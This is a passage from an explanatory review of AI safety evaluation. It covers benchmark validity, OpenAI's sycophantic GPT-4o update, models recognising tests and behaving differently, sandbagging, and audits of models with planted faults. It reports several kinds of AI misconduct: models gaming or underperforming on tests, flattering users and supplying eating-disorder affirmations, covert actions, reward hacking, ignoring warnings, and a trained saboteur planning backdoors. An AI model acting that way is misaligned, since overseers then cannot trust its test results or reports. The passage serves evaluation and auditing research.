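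About 78 percent of the papers defined the property they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 percent were contested, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example of a property with no agreed definition. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 percent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Sixteen percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

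The 53.4 percent is generous because it counts papers that only argued that their design captured what users want. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and a language model did part of the screening. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they would have to be very large to reverse the main finding that weak evidence of validity is common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, also found significant shortcomings and recommends that benchmark makers map what they cannot measure as well as what they can.

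### From the model to the product

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argued in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that most benchmarks measure the wrong thing to support claims about deployment. They imagine two medical products built on the same model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about drug interactions, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's medicines and allergies first. Testing the model alone cannot show which product is safer.

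To see what benchmarks measure, the researchers wrote a coding scheme with eight properties of how a system works with its users, such as whether it asks for clarification, remembers a user's circumstances, or lets the user control how it reaches an answer. Two trained coders from outside the team read each benchmark's documentation but did not test any models. For each property, they gave the benchmark 0 if it did not measure the property, 1 if it measured it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured it explicitly.

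The main audit covered 11 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and Chatbot Arena, and an extension added five. The coders gave the same score in 120 of 128 cases (Cohen's kappa 0.87). All 16 benchmarks received a final score of 0 for verification support, which means helping users check an answer, for example by citing sources or stating what is uncertain. Fifteen received a 0 for user control over the process.

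Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the objection that the audit is too small to describe the whole field by noting that the five benchmarks they added, including the large suites HELM and SafetyBench, showed the same pattern. This helps, but a harder test would have looked for the benchmarks most likely to measure verification support. One coder did give HELM a 1 for it, but the team settled on 0 under a rule of taking the lower score in doubtful cases. They call that rule conservative, but lower scores make it easier to conclude that a property is absent, which is what the audit found. The high agreement between coders shows that the coding is reliable but not that it is valid, since these eight properties may not be the right ones. The team accepts that a different scheme would produce a different audit.

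They also tested three models with 15 prompts and four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. A system prompt that asked for help with checking the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four system prompts. No users took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra material would help anyone catch a mistake. It does show that developers can't assume instructions that work with one model will work with another. The argument is strongest against claims based on tests of a bare model. A developer who tests the finished product, with its real instructions and tools, has answered much of it.

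### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's tests had found.

The new model's standard evaluations, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, "generally looked good". In a trial with a small number of ChatGPT users, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the model anyway because of the good trial results. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

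After the release, OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary by DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg example of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the old version the next day.

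The trial used real people with their own questions, so its inputs were realistic. It failed because it measured approval, through signals such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. People often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model can do well on all of these. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training reward, which OpenAI thinks probably made the sycophancy worse. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of signal the model had been trained to maximise, which made it poorly suited to revealing that the signal was misleading.

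OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can check it. Its admission that no release test tracked sycophancy is more credible, since a company has little reason to invent that. A test of 520 harmful requests would probably not have revealed the sycophancy either, because the updated model could have refused all of them and still told an angry user to act on impulse.

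### When a narrow score can carry a broad word

A developer can honestly use a broad word such as "safe" if it defines the word, as in "safe, in the sense that it refused all 520 AdvBench requests". But a reader may remember only "safe", so it would be better to write just "refused all 520 AdvBench requests".

A score can support claims about more than the items tested if there is evidence that the parts of the broad property are correlated. If models that refused direct requests also reliably made safe tool calls and responded well to people in distress, a refusal score could be used as a measure of all three. The results from Gupta and colleagues and from Stewart and colleagues suggest that refusal scores cannot currently be used this way. Until they can, a developer who wants to call an assistant harmless should test each part and publish the results separately, because an average can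 hide a bad result on one of them.

Comparing models on a test takes less evidence than showing that the test measures the property named in the claim. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) considers a team choosing a model for Norwegian public services, where no suitable safety benchmark may exist. It proposes checks that would let the team treat a difference in scores as evidence that one model did better on the chosen test. It states that passing these checks does not prove that the score reflects safety in those services, and leaves the team to make that case.

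As with claims that a behaviour is absent, one bad enough result is enough to show that a broad term like "harmless" doesn't apply to a model, even when the test is too narrow for a good result to show that it does.

Honesty is harder to measure than safety in one respect, because a wrong answer may come from ignorance rather than dishonesty. A test of factual questions does not separate the two, so a model can improve its score by learning more facts. OpenAI's check for lying about tools came closer to measuring honesty, because GPT-5.4 could see the tools' output. If the graders are accurate, a developer could fairly say that the model "rarely misreports its use of tools". A claim that the model is "honest" would also cover flattery, concealed doubts and statements about itself, each of which needs its own evidence.

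## Models that recognise a test

Even if the developer's test requests resemble real ones, its judge is accurate, and its score measures the property in the claim, the prediction still assumes that the assistant treats a tester's request as it would treat the same request from a user. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a reason to doubt that assumption. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue that the signs of a test have become inputs that can change what a model does. They make no claim about awareness in any philosophical sense, and the doubt does not depend on whether models are conscious.

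### Recognising a test and acting on it

People say a model recognises a test when it does any of four things, which need not occur together. It may be able to tell a test from real use. It may write that it is being tested, either in its reply or in the reasoning it writes before replying. It may guess what the test is for, such as checking honesty or coding skill. And it may behave differently as a result.

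Only a change in behaviour biases the result. A learner driver knows perfectly well that the person in the passenger seat is an examiner, but the test is still informative if she drives the same way the next day. For a model, let f₁ be its failure rate when it takes a conversation to be a test, and f₂ its failure rate when it doesn't. If it takes a share r₁ of test conversations and a share r₂ of real conversations to be tests, and the two sets are otherwise alike, then

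rate under test − rate in use = (r₁ − r₂) × (f₁ − f₂)

If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the second bracket is zero and the test is unbiased, even if the model recognises it every time. The test is also unbiased if the model mistakes real use for a test as often as it recognises a real test.

Now suppose the chat assistant always recognises a test and is more careful during one, so it fails on 0.1 percent of harmful requests in tests and 2 percent in deployment. With 100,000 harmful requests a day, a developer relying on the test results would expect about 100 harmful replies, but users would get about 2,000.

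Running more trials does not help. With 10,000 test requests, the developer would see about ten failures, giving an exact 95 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.18 percent. With a million, the interval would be about 0.09 to 0.11 percent. It narrows around 0.1 percent because all the requests reach the assistant under the same conditions. The larger test also makes the developer more confident in a number that is wrong by a factor of twenty.

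The bias is smaller if the model recognises only some of the tests. An assistant that spotted a quarter of them would fail on about 1.5 percent of the test requests, close to the true 2 percent. So it matters how often models recognise tests, provided that they also behave differently when they do.

### Asking the model, reading its reasoning and looking inside

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Ordinary chats were harder to classify. The best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 on them, and people scored 0.81. Models could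 often identify a test's purpose too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 84 percent of the time without any hint that the transcript was a test, and nearly half the time when the question was open-ended.

These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would have noticed the test while answering the original request. The question itself can make the model suspect a test. All nine models also guessed "test" too often.

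To check whether a model recognises a test, developers usually have a second model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of roughly 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. A rate like this is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model's ability to identify tests when asked and its tendency to raise the subject unprompted can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted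 fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A reader who saw only the unprompted figures would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

The same doubt applies to other reported declines. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 16 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade publication Forkast. Sol may recognise fewer tests or mention them less often.

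A third method examines the model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into text, and Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise the results. The tool found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of a test for destructive coding. It found them in under 1 percent of real conversations, which users had agreed to share. Most outside auditors can't use this method because they have no access to the model's internals. Anthropic also did not measure whether the model behaved differently in the cases the tool flagged, so the results don't show whether recognising a test affected its behaviour.

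It's also hard to check whether an internal method works, since nobody knows for certain which prompts a model has silently recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get around this in November 2026 by building a model organism, a model trained to have a known property. They trained Qwen3.5 27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, but not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. They then tried to use the model's earlier internal activity to predict whether the sign would appear. None of the three families of methods, which included ten simple statistical classifiers called linear probes, did consistently better than chance.

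This result is discouraging because the researchers think their setting was in several respects easier than the real problem. But the section sign is an imperfect label. With no extra instructions, it appeared on 91 percent of answers to MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, and on none of the answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. In 14 percent of its HarmBench replies, the original Qwen model had mentioned being evaluated. The trained model therefore mostly marks questions that look like exam questions, and it may be a poor stand-in for a model that silently recognises a safety test. The study also tested ways to detect awareness, not whether awareness made the model safer.

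### Experiments that change what the model thinks

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the recognition and keep the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in September 2025, in a study of training meant to reduce covert actions, which a model hides from the people it works for. The training reduced covert actions in tests, but it also made the models reason more about whether they were being tested. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions became more common when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed this reasoning, and less common when they introduced it.

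At least part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model's awareness that it was being tested. How much of the improvement would remain in real use is unknown, because even with reasoning about being tested suppressed, a test still differs from real work in many other ways.

Other experiments have found weaker or less consistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. They also cite work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models in both size and direction.

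*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey, covering 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When asked to tell tests from real use, 24 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.71. Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. When the researchers rewrote the prompts so that real requests could look like benchmark questions and benchmark questions could look like real requests, the best score fell to 0.62. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.68 to 0.51, almost exactly chance.

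Nayan and colleagues then gave 35 of the models harmful requests from HarmBench with different introductory lines. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the requests in their original form. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent with a line saying that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2 percent with a line saying that the situation was real. If models were careful only because they recognised a test, the first line should have lowered compliance, as it did, but the second should have raised it. A simpler explanation is that any reminder that the reply matters makes these models more cautious.

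They also presented each of 2,587 tasks as either real or hypothetical to one small model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Calling the task hypothetical reduced firm refusals from 16.5 to 10.7 percent. Compliance hardly changed, at 11.2 and 11.4 percent, because ambiguous replies replaced most of the lost refusals. For Qwen2 7B, a hypothetical framing raised compliance on HarmBench by 30 percentage points. A model that treats a test as hypothetical could therefore look less safe in the test than it is in use.

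These results fit poorly with the paper's summary, which describes benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety, and much better with its title. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less resistant to framing, but this was the only significant correlation of the 15 between the paper's measures of awareness. A single awareness score would therefore be little help in deciding how far to trust a model's test results.

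Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes Anthropic work from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on badly designed, automatically graded tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, this model refused, as the standard version did. The researchers could get it to go along with such requests by using a prompt that said it would be graded, in an environment where the grader was plainly visible. They had chosen the worst training tasks they could find, so the result shows only that such behaviour is possible. But anyone who tested this model with obviously graded tasks would have overestimated how badly it behaves with ordinary users.

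### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

Unlike those experiments, a study OpenAI published on 3 November 2026 also observed the same models in actual use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. In the test, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) calls the test "Respecting Warnings" and reports that the real situations came from anonymised Codex records.

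All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

This does not yet show that awareness caused the gap. OpenAI designs tests of this kind to bring out known misbehaviour, so the warnings in the test may have been harder to respect than those in everyday coding. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched test cases to real cases only approximately.

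Infobae reports that the models' success rate varied with what they thought the test was for. The overall rate was 46.1 percent, but it was 61.3 percent in runs where the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings and 22.8 percent in runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting malicious instructions in material that a model reads, like the hidden instruction in the scammer's email. An agent should ignore an instruction it suspects was planted, so it makes sense that one that mistook the test for a prompt injection test would ignore a legitimate warning.

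Those figures are correlations, and the scenarios that looked most like prompt injection might have been the hardest ones anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they varied what they told the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference to performance. Stating an objective shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the objective was correct.

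The experiment shows that a model's belief about the objective can change a test result, but not how much of the gap between tests and real use comes from wrong guesses. The gap was, however, largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The null result for simply telling the models that they were being evaluated is also weaker than it looks, because they already mentioned an evaluation in most test runs and the statement may have added little. Measuring the effect of awareness itself would require comparing these runs with runs in which the models took the test for real work.

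Some evidence suggests that simply being told about a test can change other models' behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls the results very tentative. The line also gave away part of the objective, since a benchmark of "agent behaviour" presumably measures more than whether the code works. The prompt may therefore be closer to OpenAI's correct-objective condition than to its bare statement.

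A test can make a model look worse than it is, although people often assume that a model behaves better when it knows it is being watched. Test scores therefore can't always be treated as a best case, with good results discounted and bad ones taken at face value. For OpenAI's six models, a regulator who took the scores at face value would have underestimated by 37 points how often one of them respected warnings.

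In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, awareness of being tested made the models look better, so it is also unsafe to assume that awareness makes models look worse. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the behaviour being tested and on what the model takes the test to be about. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a safety margin on one side. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that awareness could lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave.

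According to the same post, models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. So the test gave a poor estimate of how often any one model respects warnings, but was still somewhat useful for comparing models. Because the comparison covered only six models, it gives modest support for comparative claims.

### Newer models and older tests

In December 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's newer models detect tests more often. Infobae, for example, wrote that the ability grows with each generation. OpenAI's own statement, in *How we measure alignment*, describes the models' ability but gives no detection rates. It says that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, made-up data, and obstacles that look designed to test them. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look obviously artificial to the next.

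The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He infers that future versions will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course, but a comparison of two models can't establish that. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

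If newer models recognise more tests, comparisons between generations can be misleading even when the test stays the same. Suppose two versions of the chat assistant both fail 0.1 percent of the time when they recognise a test and 2 percent otherwise, and neither ever mistakes real use for a test. The old version recognises 20 percent of tests and the new one 80 percent. The old version will fail on 1.62 percent of test requests and the new one on 0.48 percent. The developer would report that the new assistant fails less than a third as often, although both versions fail on 2 percent of requests in real use.

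The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, removes many artificial cues, but OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated tools can still reveal that the setting is artificial. Each improvement may also stop working when the next model arrives.

Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a similar concession in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic accepts that its models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. It says this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence about alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developers intend. It adds that models may understand human monitoring better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps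 in it.

The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. This affects tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. If the model wasn't trying during the test, a low score doesn't show that it cannot help make a certain weapon. Anthropic says a model might hold back on its own or because a person told it to.

Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

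### Adjusting the claim to the gap

In *The Evaluation Differential*, published in May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers measure the gap between test and use and then limit their claims accordingly. They define the evaluation differential as

ED = P(test) − P(use)

where P is how often the model shows some behaviour when it does the same tasks in a test-like setting or in a setting like ordinary use. For the assistant that fails 0.1 percent of the time under test and 2 percent outside it, the differential is −1.9 percentage points. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could have a large one for deception and none for coding. An average over both settings cannot reveal the gap.

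The definition deliberately doesn't mention awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a result from the UK AI Security Institute in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A model could show this difference without recognising a test, but a test made up entirely of questions would still mislead.

A gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use weakens some claims but not others. The claim "the assistant can write working malware" holds regardless of the gap, because one success under test proves it. A claim about a rate, such as "the assistant fails 0.1 percent of the time", becomes weaker, but if the direction of the gap is known, the test result may still support an upper or lower bound. In OpenAI's warnings test, for example, the six models ignored warnings less often in real use than in the test, so the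 test's failure rate can serve as an upper bound for situations like the ones compared.

A claim that the failure rate is below some threshold τ can be false even though the test seems to confirm it. This happens when the differential, ED, is less than P(test) − τ. If the developer claims a failure rate below 1 percent, P(test) − τ is −0.9 points. The differential of −1.9 points is lower, so the developer should withdraw the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues think this kind of reversal is most likely for deception and other behaviours that a model has reason to suppress during a test. They want a claim treated as weakened until someone can estimate the differential.

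They also describe an audit procedure called TRACE. The auditor first writes the claim in measurable form, including the threshold and the model version. The auditor then builds a second version of the test that resembles ordinary use, and asks people who don't know which version is which to tell them apart. Next, the auditor runs the model on both versions, estimates the difference between the results, with its uncertainty, and removes suspicious features one at a time to see which matter. Finally, the auditor prints a revised claim beside the original.

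Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied their framework only to published reports of earlier incidents, without new measurements. They conclude that the training studied by OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions, but that nobody has shown a lasting reduction once the model is in use. This conclusion is reasonable, though a careful reader could have reached it without the framework. The framework's main advantage is that it would require the developer to limit its published claim to the test conditions.

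The hard part of TRACE is making the version that resembles ordinary use. If the model recognises that version as a test too, both halves of the comparison measure behaviour under test, and the differential will be near zero however large the real gap is. Blind raters are only a partial check, because a model may notice features that people miss, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge. Hsu and Arnesen avoided the problem by using records of real work, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap this way. An outside auditor has no such records and would have to trust that the imitation of ordinary use was good enough.

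## What a clean audit shows about undetected faults

Suppose an auditor spends two weeks looking for hidden faults in the chat assistant and finds none. Either the assistant has no such faults or the auditor missed them. To judge which is more likely, a reader needs to know how often this kind of audit finds a fault when one exists. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build the models they would need to measure this, but almost none publish the result.

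### How an audit works

An auditor can't look for everything, so they start with a list of suspected faults. For the chat assistant, the list might include flattering users, hiding its own mistakes and writing worse code for certain customers. For each suspected fault, the auditor writes instructions for a conversation or scenario that might trigger the fault.

In a small audit, a person then interviews the model. Anthropic says the number and complexity of possible behaviours now far exceed what researchers can test by hand, so it has other models do much of the questioning. In its tool Petri, an auditor model reads the instructions and makes up a situation, playing the user and inventing any files and tool results. The model under audit responds. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for the suspected behaviour, by default from 1 to 10.

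*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. Petri used about 700 instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts, which software condensed into a summary report and average scores. Finally, a researcher read the report and some of the highest-scoring transcripts.

The scores come from prompts chosen to provoke failures, so they do not show how often a fault will occur in use. When Anthropic audited another developer's models, it said it was looking for the most concerning actions they might take, regardless of how likely the situations were in the real world.

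### What more access adds

An auditor with ordinary chat access can write system prompts, send messages and continue a conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how much further access helps.

An auditor who controls a model's raw input can write the first words of its reply and let it continue, which is called prefilling. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, or remove the chat format and have it complete a piece of text. A model that has learned to withhold information in conversation may reveal it in these ways. Treutlein's team trained a model to sabotage Anthropic, then gave it the opening words "The next time I'm deployed". It completed the sentence with a plan to put vulnerabilities and backdoors in the company's systems.

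An auditor with access to the model's internals can read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into components that researchers have labelled with topics. A logit lens shows which words the model ranks highest partway through its computation, and an activation oracle is a second model that describes the activations in words. The auditor can also steer the model by changing its activations, for example to push it towards more honest answers.

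Training data can show why a model might have a fault. Half of the AuditBench models learned their faults from 40,000 documents describing them, so anyone who read a few of the documents would know what to look for. Ordinary training data doesn't describe the model's faults, but training records can still suggest where to look. For example, GPT-4o's training reward included thumbs-up ratings, which were a reason to check for flattery before the release.

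### From a clean audit to a probability

Audit sensitivity is the probability that an audit finds a fault when the fault is present. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a fault when there is none. If π is the probability of a hidden fault before the audit, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then Bayes' rule gives

P(fault, given a clean audit) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

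If 50 of 1,000 assistants (5 percent) have a hidden fault, an audit with 60 percent sensitivity finds 30 of them and clears the other 20. If the audit never raises a false alarm, it also clears all 950 sound assistants. Of the 970 assistants cleared, 20, or about 2.1 percent, have a fault. With 95 percent sensitivity, that share falls to about 0.3 percent.

If the audit with 60 percent sensitivity also flags a fifth of the sound assistants, the probability of a fault after a clean audit rises only to 2.6 percent. The effect on its warnings is larger, because it would flag 190 sound assistants and 30 faulty ones. Of those warnings, 86 percent would be false, and people might start to ignore them.

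A clean audit multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by (1 − s)/(1 − f), where s is the audit's chance of eliciting harmful behaviour from an unsafe model and f is its chance of eliciting it from an acceptably safe one. Kaur uses this likelihood ratio to show why a red team's success rate means little alone. She imagines two procedures that both elicit harmful behaviour from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time. The first also elicits it from an acceptably safe model 10 percent of the time, and the second does so 85 percent of the time. If the first procedure fails against the assistant, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, and a 5 percent prior probability that the assistant is unsafe falls to 0.6 percent. If the second fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and the same prior falls only to 3.4 percent. Five failures in a row by the second procedure provide slightly less evidence of safety than one failure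 by the first (2.92 bits against 3.17).

Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but red teams do often report only the 90 percent, which is the same for both procedures. She also warns against counting each question as a separate trial. An expert who asks a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with a different person or random seed and use nothing learned in the first.

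Sensitivity is also an average over the faults a model might have. If an audit always finds half of the plausible faults and never finds the other half, its sensitivity is 50 percent, and repeating it will not uncover the faults it missed.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted faults

Researchers measure sensitivity with auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model organism and ask auditors who don't know what the fault is to find it.

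Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of a deliberately planted fault in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and trained it to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found it. That result alone is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do with a different fault.

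Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports similar tests of automated auditors. An agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate is 35 to 93 percent.

Treutlein's team tested the combination of automated and human auditing that Anthropic uses before releases. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting files or breaking code, and included two versions without that training. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge from the Petri results which versions had been trained to sabotage. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three trained versions and below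 50 percent for each of the other two.

The automated part would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report omitted it and the average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. The few transcripts that showed sabotage were outnumbered by thousands that showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues add that the averages would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

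Catching all three sabotaging models shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that sensitivity to such models is above 37 percent. Raising no false alarms on two harmless models is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent. The game was also easier than a real audit because Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage and the researchers had not trained the models to hide it from auditors. They expect a model that disguised its sabotage as honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

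### AuditBench

The February 2026 benchmark AuditBench uses many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and praising everything that Anthropic researchers write. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

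The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten to be right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Some overall results are below. "In batches" means a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the replies.

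| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 percent |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 percent |
| Results from Petri with its default instructions | 30.9 percent |
| Prefilling, user messages or text completion, one at a time | 34.5 to 35.0 percent |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6 percent |
| User messages in batches | 53.2 percent |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0 percent |

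Tools that read or alter the model's internals did worse than the batch tools. Five such tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger training.

How the researchers planted the fault mattered even more than the tools. Text completion in batches succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on the models trained on documents with the milder concealment. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent on the models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. If real audits had these sensitivities and no false alarms, a clean result would reduce a 5 percent prior probability of a fault to 0.7 percent in the first case but only to 3.9 percent in the second. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which case is closer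 to their own.

The success rates are hard to use as sensitivities for two reasons. First, allowing an agent ten guesses is generous, since one that named flattery every time would be right about all four models that flatter. A real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was true. Second, every model in the main comparison has a planted fault, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. However, a more capable agent with more time would probably find more of the faults.

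### Why useful tools did not always help

Sheshadri's team also checked, without using the agent, whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check made little difference to the agent's performance or worsened it. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have used single text completions, it never tried one. When it prefilled the model's response, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

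Some tools drew the agent away from better methods. In runs where it read the Petri summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as in runs without them, and in half of the runs with summaries its questions were about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

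The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

When the agent followed up a clue, the tool could help a lot. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. If a developer reports only that an audit used an interpretability tool, readers therefore learn little about the audit's sensitivity. Readers would need the success rate of the whole procedure, including whoever interpreted the tool's output.

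### How the auditor's set-up changes the score

An audit's results also depend on the resources available to the auditor model. In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (*Audit tools of the trade*) ran Petri on coding agents with two auditor models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran 20 audits for nearly every combination of models, behaviour and resources, and a panel of three other models scored the transcripts.

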